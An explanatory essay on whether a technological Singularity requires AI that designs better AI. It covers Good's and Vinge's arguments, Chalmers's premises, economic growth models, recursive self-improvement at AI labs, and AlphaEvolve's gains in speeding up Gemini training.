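# Whether the Singularity requires AI that designs better AI, and the case for gradual progress

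## What the Singularity, an intelligence explosion and AGI mean

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology changes too fast for people to predict or control. Writers disagree about what would cause it. In the best-known account, AI systems become able to design better AI systems, each generation builds the next one sooner, and machine ability climbs far past the human level in a short time. This rapid climb is called an intelligence explosion. It is one possible cause of the Singularity, though many writers use the two terms interchangeably. Other writers instead expect AI to improve and spread in small steps, as electricity and computers did, with people adjusting along the way.

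### Where the idea came from

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function stops behaving in an orderly way. For instance, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and it has no value at zero. The earliest known use of the word for human history is in Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann*, an obituary of the mathematician who helped found computing and game theory. Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. The wording is Ulam's, and it concerns the pace of technology in general, with no mention of thinking machines.

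I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, brought machines into the idea. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that once a machine is "good enough", people can set it to design an even better one, and an "explosion" will follow. Later writers quote the version in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. There he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain artificial neural circuitry on a vast scale, which fairly describes the systems that companies build today. He wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, and declined to guess what principles they would use.

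Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer and mathematician at San Diego State University, gave the Singularity its present meaning in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor. The paper quoted Good's argument and made it part of a broader one about how fast minds solve problems. Vinge reasoned that animals often adapt to new problems no faster than natural selection works, while people can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials much faster still would be as far ahead of people as people are of animals, and among other things they would create even more intelligent minds, at ever shorter intervals. Vinge called the event "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He said that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or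 after 2030.

Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind when he spoke of a singularity, whereas Vinge saw superhuman intelligence as its essence. He listed AI as one of several routes to such intelligence. Without superhuman intelligence, he expected only a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb. Both senses of the word remain in use, so some of the disagreement over whether a Singularity is coming is about which sense a speaker has in mind.

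### Good's argument in steps

Good fitted the argument into two sentences. Spelled out, it runs as follows.

1. Suppose that people build an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual work.
2. Designing machines is intellectual work.
3. The machine is therefore a better designer than the people who designed it, and it can design a better machine than they did.
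4. The new machine is a better designer again, so the step repeats. An intelligence explosion follows and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century. No one did, but his argument does not depend on the date.

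Good's argument depends on two assumptions that he did not defend in the passage. One is that the first machine is good at design. He secures this by definition, since a machine that surpasses people in *all* intellectual work must also surpass them at designing machines. Actual systems have uneven abilities, and a chess program that can beat every grandmaster cannot design anything. The argument does not apply to a machine that outdoes people at a great many tasks but is a mediocre engineer, and such a machine could well come first. Good stated this condition more openly in 1959, when he wrote "good enough", although he did not specify how good the machine had to be. His later comparison is also with a single clever person, whereas large organisations design today's AI systems, using hundreds of specialists and a great deal of equipment. Outdoing one of those specialists is easier than outdoing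 the organisation.

The other assumption is that the repeated steps do not shrink. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is ten points better on some scale of ability, the successor designs one that is five points better, the next gain is two and a half points, and so on. Every machine is better than the one that designed it, as step 4 requires, but the total gain never reaches twenty points. Whether real gains would shrink like this depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder compared with how quickly the designers improve.

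A chain that produced one better machine every thirty years would eventually surpass human intelligence, but it would be too slow to call an explosion. Good's passage doesn't specify how long each step takes. Vinge added the idea that the intervals would get shorter and shorter. He also described how the process might stall. If nobody managed to automate the increasingly complex design work behind hardware progress, that progress would level off, leaving the world with very powerful machines that it could not improve any further.

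### Recursive self-improvement, AGI and superintelligence

Researchers now usually call the repeating step recursive self-improvement, or RSI. In RSI, AI systems improve AI systems, including their successors, and each improvement helps to produce the next. The word "self" is a little misleading because it covers two quite different cases.

An AI system can edit itself, rewriting its own program or the stored numbers that determine its behaviour, and continue running as a more capable version of itself. Alternatively, it can stay as it is and contribute code, experiments or data to a successor that later takes over its work. Good's machine belongs to the successor case, as does most of what AI companies now do. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes how a company hands a large share of its coding and experiments to its AI, so the next model arrives sooner and takes on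 still more of the work, which brings the following model forward too. A program that edited itself might, in principle, change within minutes, but a successor has to be built, trained and tested, which requires computer chips and electricity and can take months. The time from one system to the better one it helps to build is called the generation time.

Definitions of recursive self-improvement also differ in how much human involvement they allow. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet". Scientific American, reporting on the same post, used a looser test, describing systems that do so "with little human input". AI can also contribute to its own improvement while people still carry out several of the steps,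 and the process can speed up as they hand over more of the work. Two observers can therefore agree on all the facts about a laboratory and still disagree over whether recursive self-improvement has begun there.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most or all intellectual tasks. Definitions differ over which tasks count and which people set the standard, and some require AI to surpass people. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, for example, describes AGI as machines outperforming humans on most tasks. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual fields, and Good's ultraintelligent machine is an early version of the idea. Vinge distinguished a "weakly" superhuman mind, which would be like a human one but faster, from a "strongly" superhuman mind, which would differ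 in kind. To show the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog time, would ever arrive at a human insight.

AGI and superintelligence are levels of ability, while recursive self-improvement is a process that need not accompany either. A system that is excellent at AI research but very poor at arguing a legal case could begin improving itself well short of AGI. Another system might match people at everything but cost so much to run that it adds little to a company's existing research staff.

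### How people build a language model

Most of the current debate concerns large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each is a neural network, a very large mathematical function containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers set up the network and then run a training procedure that finds useful values for the weights, rather than programming the model's abilities by hand.

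Pre-training comes first. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The procedure compares this prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more probable. It repeats this over trillions of words. Grammar, facts, computer code and reasoning all help with prediction, so the network learns some of each.

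The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but mostly just continues whatever text it receives. Engineers therefore train it further, largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as solving a mathematics problem or repairing a faulty program, and a scoring procedure checks whether the answer matches or the program passes its tests. Engineers then use the scores to adjust the weights so that high-scoring kinds of attempts become more likely. Companies use this method to make models helpful in conversation and to train them as agents, which work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed, so a model does not grow more capable by answering questions. This is one reason improvement at present comes through successor models.

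Developing AI models takes compute, the computation that specialised chips perform. Companies use training compute to produce a model and experiment compute to test research ideas, and they have to divide the same chips between the two. A full-sized training run is expensive and can last for months, so researchers try out changes on small models first. Not every improvement in a small model carries over to a large one, and judging which ones will is a good part of a researcher's skill.

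AI research covers all of this work: ideas, code, experiments, data and training runs. According to Huang's commentary on Anthropic's post, the company divides it into parts that include engineering, experimentation, review and research judgement. In a typical project, a researcher might suspect that adding more worked proofs to the training text would improve a model's mathematics. She collects and cleans the proofs, writes the code for a dozen small training runs with different proportions of them, and starts the runs. Two crash, and she spends an afternoon finding out why. One result looks too good, and she finds that test questions had got into the training text. After she fixes that, a modest gain remains. She then has to decide whether the gain would hold in a model a thousand times larger, and whether her idea should go into the next big run ahead of her colleagues' ideas.

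"AI doing AI research" can refer to any part of that story. An AI system might only write the code. It might also run the experiments, track down the crashes and spot the contaminated result, while the researcher chooses the question and judges the answer. It would meet Anthropic's definition only if it also did the choosing and judging, for the whole range of work that goes into a new model.

Researchers need a common scale to track how capable successive models are. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. It uses 37 benchmarks, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Anthropic has an internal version, the AECI, for its own models.

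### What is in dispute

A Singularity without AI that designs better AI is at least conceivable, because Ulam's account of his conversation with von Neumann mentions only the acceleration of technology, and Vinge allowed for routes to superhuman intelligence that do not involve AI.

Even if AI can design better AI, progress can still slow down if each improvement makes the next one harder to find or if the work has to wait for chips and experiments.

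METR, a nonprofit that assesses the abilities and risks of AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal research. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR reported on 5 November 2026 that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. METR also found that AI could not yet, fully on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training a model.

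## Whether a Singularity needs AI that designs better AI

Whether a Singularity needs AI that designs better AI depends on how a writer defines the word. An intelligence explosion needs such AI, or something very close to it, because the definition includes a loop in which AI improves AI. Other writers use "Singularity" to mean the arrival of a superhuman mind by any route, a general speeding up of technology, or runaway economic growth. Growth has a different source in each of these, and AI that designs AI might contribute but isn't necessary. Such AI isn't always sufficient either, because the loop can start and then fade.

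### The loop inside an intelligence explosion

"Designing better AI" covers several kinds of work. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves the programs and training methods that produce AI. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design that companies such as Nvidia and TSMC do now. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips, so more AI can run.

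Forethought, a research organisation, thinks AI will probably take over the software loop first. That loop also has the shortest delays, because each cycle requires training a new model, while chip production has to wait for new factories. The production loop needs hardly any design, since the amount of AI at work would grow even if robots kept building the same chip. This differs from Good's account, in which each machine is cleverer than the one before.

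The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion". Suppose that computers double in speed with every two years of design work, and that human-level AI systems running on those computers do the work. After two years the designers run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one calendar year, the one after that six months, and so on. All the doublings fit within four years. The designers get faster but no smarter. Either explosion could happen without the other. Chalmers accepts that physical limits would stop both short of infinity, but he thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near those limits.

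### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

Chalmers turned Good's two sentences into an argument with separate premises, so that a critic has to say which one fails. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

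1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using an ability they have, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

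Chalmers gives two main arguments for the first premise, neither of which requires AI to design anything. One is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it by simulating its inner workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. In 2010, he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one-half, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

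The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. Human engineers can make all of these improvements, so this premise also does not require AI that designs better AI. Biological reproduction creates human-level minds but is not extendible, because parents cannot have more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing. Brain emulation has the same weakness, since even a perfect copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning looks much more promising because engineers can improve the learning algorithm and run it for longer. Today's language models come from machine learning, so the second premise will be fairly strong if models of this kind reach the human level. A critic could still maintain that human intelligence is at the limit of what people can build,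 although Chalmers sees little reason to believe it.

The third premise introduces the loop. Chalmers supposes that the first AI+ builds a successor whose intelligence exceeds its own by at least as much as the first AI+ exceeded its creator, that the successor does the same, and so on up to AI++. This requires that more intelligence always bring a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and regards it as the most crucial assumption in the argument.

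The outcome depends heavily on this assumption. If every generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, 49 generations bring a hundredfold increase. If the gains start at 10 percent and halve each time, the total never gets more than about 21 percent above the starting point. Chalmers considers this second pattern and calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He answers that small differences in design ability seem to have large effects. The gap between Alan Turing and an average person, he suggests, is the gap between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. This is weak evidence about the fortieth improvement to a mature design, because Turing worked when the field was new and its first big ideas were still undiscovered. The philosopher David Thorstad rejects the assumption, partly because good ideas tend to get harder to find.

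Intelligence also has no natural unit. For any scale on which the argument succeeds, someone can construct another on which it fails, so Chalmers asks for a scale that fits ordinary judgements of who or what is more intelligent. He also offers a version of the argument that does not rely on a notion of intelligence. It needs one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about, such as solving scientific problems. If the link is weak, programming ability could explode with little effect on the rest of the world. Chalmers treats the strength of such links as an open question, though he suspects that enough of them hold. He adds that the process could in principle begin with a system far below the human level overall, provided it could design a better one.

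The argument implies that the loop is sufficient for superintelligence, given proportional gains and no defeaters, but not that it is necessary. If human engineers can extend a method from AI to AI+, they may be able to keep extending it to AI++ themselves, though more slowly. This would produce superintelligence without an intelligence explosion.

### Vinge's other routes

Vinge listed four ways a mind greater than a human one might arise. Engineers might build a superhumanly intelligent computer. A large computer network might "wake up" together with its users. People might become so closely connected to computers that they count as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain. In the last three, people are part of the superhuman mind.

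He gave most space to combining people and computers, which he called intelligence amplification. He thought this was probably a much easier route than AI. He argued that evolution has already solved the hardest problems in human beings, so extending human abilities should be easier than working out what a mind is and then making one. He guessed in 1993 that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test. His suggestions included teams of people and computers at chess tournaments, and groupware that would make a committee more effective than its members. He thought the internet was advancing fastest of all and might bring about the Singularity before anything else did.

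In Vinge's account, the first superhuman mind therefore does not require AI that designs AI. Minds would still go on to create more intelligent successors, but those minds could be people with implants. Chalmers doubts that this process would get very far while it kept a biological core, because brain tissue is slow and its structure may impose other limits. He expects brain enhancement to be at best a first stage, after which designers would drop the biology. If he is right, Vinge's human routes would start without AI that designs AI but later need something like it.

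### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who popularized the idea with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, bases his forecast on the history of technology. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that each generation of technology supplies better tools for making the next, so progress accelerates. Any single technology eventually levels off, but by then another is usually ready to replace it. In computing, vacuum tubes replaced relays, transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and integrated circuits replaced single transistors, while the price of a calculation kept falling. Kurzweil extrapolates such trends to predict human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045, and he repeated both dates in 2024.

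In Kurzweil's account, AI that designs AI is not necessary to start the acceleration. People have used tools to make better tools since toolmaking began, just as engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's, and progress was accelerating long before any machine could design anything by itself. Kurzweil expects machines to do more and more of the work as 2045 approaches, but he sees this as keeping progress on the same curve.

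Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of superintelligence, objected in 2007 that Kurzweil's Singularity cannot be the event that Good and Vinge described. Good expected progress to accelerate sharply once machines took over the designing, and Vinge thought nobody could predict what would happen after that point. Kurzweil extends his curve past it. His forecast therefore depends on old trends continuing after machines take over the work from the people who produced those trends, and the earlier part of the curve cannot show whether they would. Chalmers objected that hardware trends are a poor guide because software is the biggest bottleneck. Larger training runs on more chips have since produced much of the progress in language models, which favours Kurzweil on this point more than Chalmers expected.

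### Hanson's economy of copied minds

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, describes a very fast transition that requires no mind smarter than a human's. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, he supposes that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run an emulation of it, an "em", on a computer. An em can do any desk work the original person could, and its owner can copy it.

Copying workers would speed up economic growth, which labour now holds back. A firm can order more machines within months, but another engineer takes more than twenty years to raise and educate. An em economy could make engineers as fast as factories can make computers. It could also run them faster than a biological brain by using more hardware. Hanson estimates that such an economy might double in size about every month, compared with about every fifteen years for the world economy today.

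Growth at that pace would be too fast for ordinary people to follow, so it fits the broad sense of Singularity. It would come from copying ems and running them at high speed. Ems would no doubt add to the growth by improving computers and emulation software, but the scenario doesn't need AI that designs more intelligent AI. Such AI wouldn't be sufficient either, because the scenario requires a way to scan and emulate brains, which nobody has yet. The economic reasoning partly applies to language models, because a company can run as many copies of a trained model as its chips allow. But Hanson's conclusion follows for language models only if the copies can replace nearly all human work, as he assumes ems could.

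### Runaway growth in economic models

Economists have studied versions of the Singularity in which output runs away, and here the arithmetic is simple enough to follow. Suppose that machines can do every job in the production of goods. Yearly output is then

Y = A × K

where K is the stock of machines and A is the amount each one produces in a year. If the economy reinvests a share s of its output in new machines, and a share d of the old machines wears out each year, the stock grows at the rate s × A − d. With A at 0.4, s at 25 percent and d at 5 percent, it grows by 5 percent a year. Once ordinary technical progress has doubled A, it grows by 15 percent, and after a second doubling by 35 percent. In a normal economy this does not happen, because extra machines are of little use without extra workers to run them.

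Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, call this pattern a "Type I" growth explosion, in which growth rates increase without bound but remain finite at any point in time (definition included in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). The machines in the example never improve their own design. Even if people make all the technical progress, at the same pace as before, growth accelerates because the machines' output goes into more machines.

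An economic singularity doesn't require complete automation. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) asks whether information technology could produce one while people continue to work. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace labour with capital. In an economy with a fixed number of workers where capital initially earns 30 percent of income, a thousandfold increase in effective capital multiplies output by about 24 if the elasticity is 1.25. At 0.8, the same increase only triples output, and no amount of capital could raise it much beyond four times its original level, because labour becomes the bottleneck.

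Nordhaus's illustration uses the figure of 1.25 and lets technology improve capital by a steady 10 percent a year. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog about an early version of the paper, points out that economic growth then accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. Nordhaus also tested six of the model's predictions against economic data, and in that early version four had the wrong sign. The economy was not on the path to this kind of Singularity when he looked, but his data predate ChatGPT and cannot show whether it has moved onto that path since.

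The result is stronger if machines also take over the search for new ideas. More output then funds more machine researchers, who raise A, which raises output again. If this feedback is strong enough, output in the model approaches infinity at a definite date, much as 1/x does when x shrinks to zero. Aghion and colleagues call this a "Type II" explosion. No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so the sensible reading is that growth becomes extremely fast until something outside the model stops it.

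This second kind of explosion does need a research loop, but the research can be about anything that raises output, including AI, batteries, crops and machine tools. An AI that was excellent at designing AI and useless elsewhere would not be enough. Aghion and colleagues explain why using an observation by the economist William Baumol. When some activities become much more productive, they also become cheap, and the slow activities take up a growing share of spending and effort. Growth may then depend on activities that are essential but hard to improve.

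### Degrees of self-improvement

Even where the loop is necessary, its strength can vary. In September 2026 the futurist and science fiction author Ramez Naam divided AI self-improvement into five types. In Type 1, AI makes human researchers more productive. In Types 2 to 4, AI does more and more of the research on its own, but each improvement takes more effort than the last. Type 5 is the runaway loop, which would require each improvement to make the next one easier.

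Naam finds real progress on the first two types. AI already helps researchers and engineers inside AI companies, and powerful models can train and improve smaller ones. He sees no clear evidence yet for Type 3, although the Chinese company Alibaba has made some strong claims, and certainly none for Type 4. He expects autonomous self-improvement to arrive at some point, but doubts it would lead to Type 5 without a major conceptual breakthrough, because he estimates that the present loop is several times too weak even to sustain itself.

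Types 1 to 4 differ in how much the AI does without help, while Type 5 depends on what the work yields. A laboratory could therefore replace its last human researcher with AI and still see progress slow down, because the AI systems would face the same increasingly difficult problems that the people did. Chalmers's proportionality thesis expresses the same requirement as Type 5. Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement covers only autonomy, so a company's announcement that it had met the definition would not show whether an intelligence explosion was under way.

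### Altman's claim that the Singularity has begun

In July 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said that "we are now, like, in the singularity". He described the change as "one crazy exponential" with no single tipping point. According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Elon Musk had made a similar claim a few weeks earlier, and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis had said in May that humanity was at the "foothills of the singularity". Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang dismissed such talk as speculative and "made up".

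Altman's statement is easiest to defend in what Chalmers calls the loose sense of "singularity", in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences. It also fits Kurzweil's smooth curve fairly well. But neither specifies how fast the change must be, so the statement is hard to refute and therefore not very informative.

It has less support under the stricter senses of the term. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic is evidence that a loop exists, but one acceleration is far from a series of ever shorter generations, and the most important stages of training still depend on people. In Naam's terms, this is nearer to Type 1 or 2 than to Type 5. Under the economists' versions, output growth would rise year after year, which impressive software alone does not establish.

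Vinge's version requires a mind beyond the human level. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, question whether that comparison makes sense, because they deny that people and machines can be ranked on a single scale. AI vastly exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do, and they argue that its fluent language tempts us to see a mind catching up with our own. If they are right, there may be no particular day on which AI overtakes people. However, their argument is stronger against a single measure of intelligence than against an intelligence explosion, because Chalmers's second version needs only one self-amplifying ability, and a system could be good at AI research while still being hopeless at children's tasks.

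Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute, suggested that nobody might notice the moment. Someone falling into a black hole crosses the event horizon, the point of no return, while everything around them seems the same as before. Ordinary life in 2026 is therefore only weak evidence that Altman is wrong, though it isn't evidence that he is right. Bostrom is more cautious about the technology than his comparison suggests. He sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but thinks that current AI cannot learn continually. He says working with it is like having a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

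The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined the word. He tried several meanings and found that none applied. The age of abundance that some executives promise has not arrived. People could still switch these systems off if they wanted to, so technology has not escaped human control. Employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI have quietly rehired people. His point about rehiring is easier to answer than his complaint about definitions. Rehiring bears on how useful AI is to ordinary firms, but it is weak evidence about whether AI is speeding up AI research, which might happen inside a few laboratories long before it affected employment elsewhere.

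### Whether the difference matters

Noah Smith, the economics writer who published Naam's essay on his blog, doubts that it matters much whether an intelligence explosion occurs. In his introduction to the essay, he wrote that the AI of 2040 will look godlike either way. In November 2026 he observed that AI had gone in about three years from failing at addition to solving problems that had defeated every human mathematician, and that nobody counts this as an intelligence explosion. He argued that a few more years of steady progress would make AI superhuman in most fields. Smith also expects the economic effects to be abrupt in either case. A technology tends to spread quickly through an industry once it is useful enough to adopt, as electric power did in factories, so smooth progress in AI could still produce sudden change in one industry after another.

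He also drew the policy conclusion that if some level of ability sets off an explosion, halving the pace of progress only postpones it, perhaps from 2028 to 2030 or from 2032 to 2037. He does not believe anyone could stop progress completely.

The best answer to Smith is that even if the destination is the same, speed determines how much time people have to react. Smith himself allows that slowing AI down might give safety research time to catch up if progress is steady, and he expects an explosion to leave that research behind at once. Suppose testers need three months to find a dangerous flaw in a new model. If a successor takes a year to build, they can report the flaw before the company trains the successor, but if it takes two weeks, six more generations will have followed by the time they finish, each perhaps with the same flaw and more ability to do harm. Legislatures, courts and schools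 need far longer than three months. Passing a law and beginning to enforce it takes about two to five years, the same amount of time that Smith regards as a small gain.

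## The lawn-mower analogy: whether skill at one task carries over to designing AI

An intelligence explosion requires AI that is good at designing AI, but most of the systems that have impressed people are good at something else. A lawn mower cuts grass far better than a person with shears, but it can do nothing else, and mowing better brings it no closer to designing a better mower. Similarly, an AI system that excels at the tasks people give it need not become generally intelligent or able to improve itself.

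The analogy claims both that a machine can be superb at one job and useless at every other, and that doing a job takes different skills from building the machine that does it. Either claim can be true without the other. A smartphone does hundreds of jobs but cannot design a phone, while a program that only arranges circuits on a chip is doing part of the work of designing computers. So evidence that AI systems are narrow is not evidence that they cannot design AI, since designing AI might be the narrow task they do well.

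"Need not" in the conclusion means only that great skill at a task can exist without general intelligence or self-improvement, and one mower is enough to prove that. To support the stronger conclusion that today's AI *will not* become general or improve itself, one would have to show that today's AI resembles a mower in the relevant ways.

### Systems that do one thing well

The AI researcher Alan Bundy defended a version of the claim about breadth in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017). Like Riemer and Peter, he rejected a single scale of intelligence. He instead pictured a space with many dimensions, in which AI systems have very high expertise in very narrow areas and none elsewhere.

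Bundy's examples were the best-known successes of the previous twenty years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov but could not move the pieces on a physical board. IBM's Watson beat the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 but could not play chess. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 but could play only Go. Engineers could connect such systems through what Bundy calls a "Big Switch", which sends each task to the right system. He reported that researchers generally consider this inadequate because people routinely combine several abilities to solve one problem.

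Bundy expected the areas of success to widen and the areas of "dumbness" to shrink without ever disappearing. He foresaw people directing a coalition of specialised systems, similar to the AI services that the engineer Eric Drexler has described. He also borrowed a comparison with flight from the cognitive scientist Maggie Boden. Engineers could build ever more accurate imitations of a bird, but the cost would keep rising, and aeroplanes already fly well enough. Bundy thought people would build many different machines for similar reasons, each with as much intelligence as its task needs.

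Engineers had built each of these systems for one job, so the comparison with a mower was fair. But Bundy's argument does not rule out that AI research could be one of the narrow areas machines will master. He remarked in passing that AI systems were increasingly improving themselves, and gave this as a reason to check them more carefully.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017), who once ran MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, argued that people tend to overlook how narrow such systems are because they constantly judge one another's general competence from a single performance. If a stranger gives sensible directions, a tourist assumes that the stranger can also explain how to pay for the bus. If someone describes a photo as people playing Frisbee in a park, listeners assume that the speaker knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether a person could eat one. The image-labelling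 programs of 2017 could produce the same description but could not answer either question about Frisbees. Brooks concluded that people badly misjudge machines when they apply this habit to them.

A more recent case of the same mistake dates from around 2023, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be AGI, given how hard the problems are. Sanderson replied that it would be one more benchmark. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, and Patel conceded in a later interview, *Grant Sanderson*, that the answer had been right. A teenager who wins that medal can usually learn to do most office jobs, but the AI systems could not yet do so.

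Brooks's examples have dated badly, however. Current chatbots easily answer the Frisbee questions. He also wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class, which he took as a sign that AI-designed AI was far away. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* reports that by 2026 staff at the leading AI companies were saying that AI wrote a large fraction of their code. The limits of AI systems therefore have to be measured again in every generation. Brooks's warning against inferring broader ability from skill at one task still holds, including for coding. A language model may program superbly without being able to judge which programs are worth writing, though a person with that skill usually can.

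### Machines that already help to make machines

The claim about design is true of mowers, which aren't used to make other mowers. But some machines are used to make more of their own kind. Lathes, for example, cut parts for new lathes. Kurzweil cited the use of tools to make better tools as a reason to expect ever faster progress.

In *When Machines Improve Machines*, the writer Magnus Vinding uses the same fact to argue against an intelligence explosion. He writes that new tools come out of an enormous system of existing tools, and that human ingenuity is only one component of it. Computer programs already produce drawings and calculations that no person could, and designers in almost every field depend on them. *Superintelligence is already here, today* cites a famous example from mathematics, the 1970s proof of the four-colour theorem, in which mathematicians had a computer work through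 the cases by brute force. In Vinding's view, superhuman abilities have therefore long helped to create further superhuman abilities, and the result has been continued growth with no abrupt explosion.

Vinding takes his main example from a 2010 essay by Naam. Intel designs each processor with hundreds of engineers and many computers. Faster processors let those computers run more detailed simulations and take over more of the engineers' work, which helps Intel produce the next processor. Despite this direct feedback loop, Intel's growth rate fell as the company got larger, and so did Google's. Naam explained this by saying that positive feedback always meets negative feedback somewhere. Vinding adds that even a million times as many software designers would soon be limited by hardware and energy.

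Vinding reaches nearly the same conclusion as the lawn-mower argument, but he starts from the opposite premise, that machines do help to design machines. His argument is stronger because it still holds if AI is useful in AI research. The Intel example supports it less than it seems to, though. A company's growth depends on finding customers as well as on the quality of its product, and by Brooks's count the number of components on a chip kept doubling for fifty years. People also remained essential in every cycle of chip design at Intel, so the history of chips cannot settle the disputed question of whether the pattern would change if machines did all the designing.

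### AI research as a task: the case of AlphaEvolve

A machine as narrow as a lawn mower could start the loop of AI designing better AI if designing AI were the one job it did. Chalmers's second version of the argument allows for this. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* says that much of this job is software engineering, such as finding ways to make complex software run better.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve shows what a system can contribute when it does part of this job. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes how it works. A person supplies a working program, which can be crude, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes a scoring function that runs any version of the program and returns a number. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps.

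1. It selects an earlier version of the program from a database and puts it into a prompt, together with other versions and their scores.
2. Language models propose changes to the code. In the 2025 system, a fast model supplied many suggestions and a more capable one supplied occasional better ones.
3. The scoring function tests each new version, often on easy cases first, so that broken programs drop out cheaply.
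4. The promising versions go into the database, and later rounds build on them.

The language models can make any number of bad suggestions without spoiling the result, because only versions that score well are kept. Google used AlphaEvolve on several parts of the hardware and software it uses to build and run AI. Novikov and colleagues, Google DeepMind (2025) and Google Cloud reported the gains below.

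| What AlphaEvolve improved | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| A matrix-multiplication routine used in training Gemini, Google's language model | 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent |
| FlashAttention, a routine that many language models use | Up to 32.5 percent faster |
| The scheduling of jobs in Google's data centres | 0.7 percent of the company's computing capacity recovered, on average |
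| An arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips | A simpler circuit with the same function |
| A method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers | 48 multiplications, where the best earlier method of this kind, from 1969, used 49 |

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models and has shortened the training of models in the same family. Novikov and colleagues found that it works better with a stronger underlying model. This completes a loop in which a better Gemini makes a better AlphaEvolve, which then shortens the training of the next Gemini.

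The loop is weak, because a training run that used to last 100 days would now last 99. If a 23 percent speedup of one routine saves 1 percent of the total, that routine took up only about 5 percent of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5 days. The proportional saving in engineers' time was much larger. Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve reduced the work of speeding up such routines from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments.

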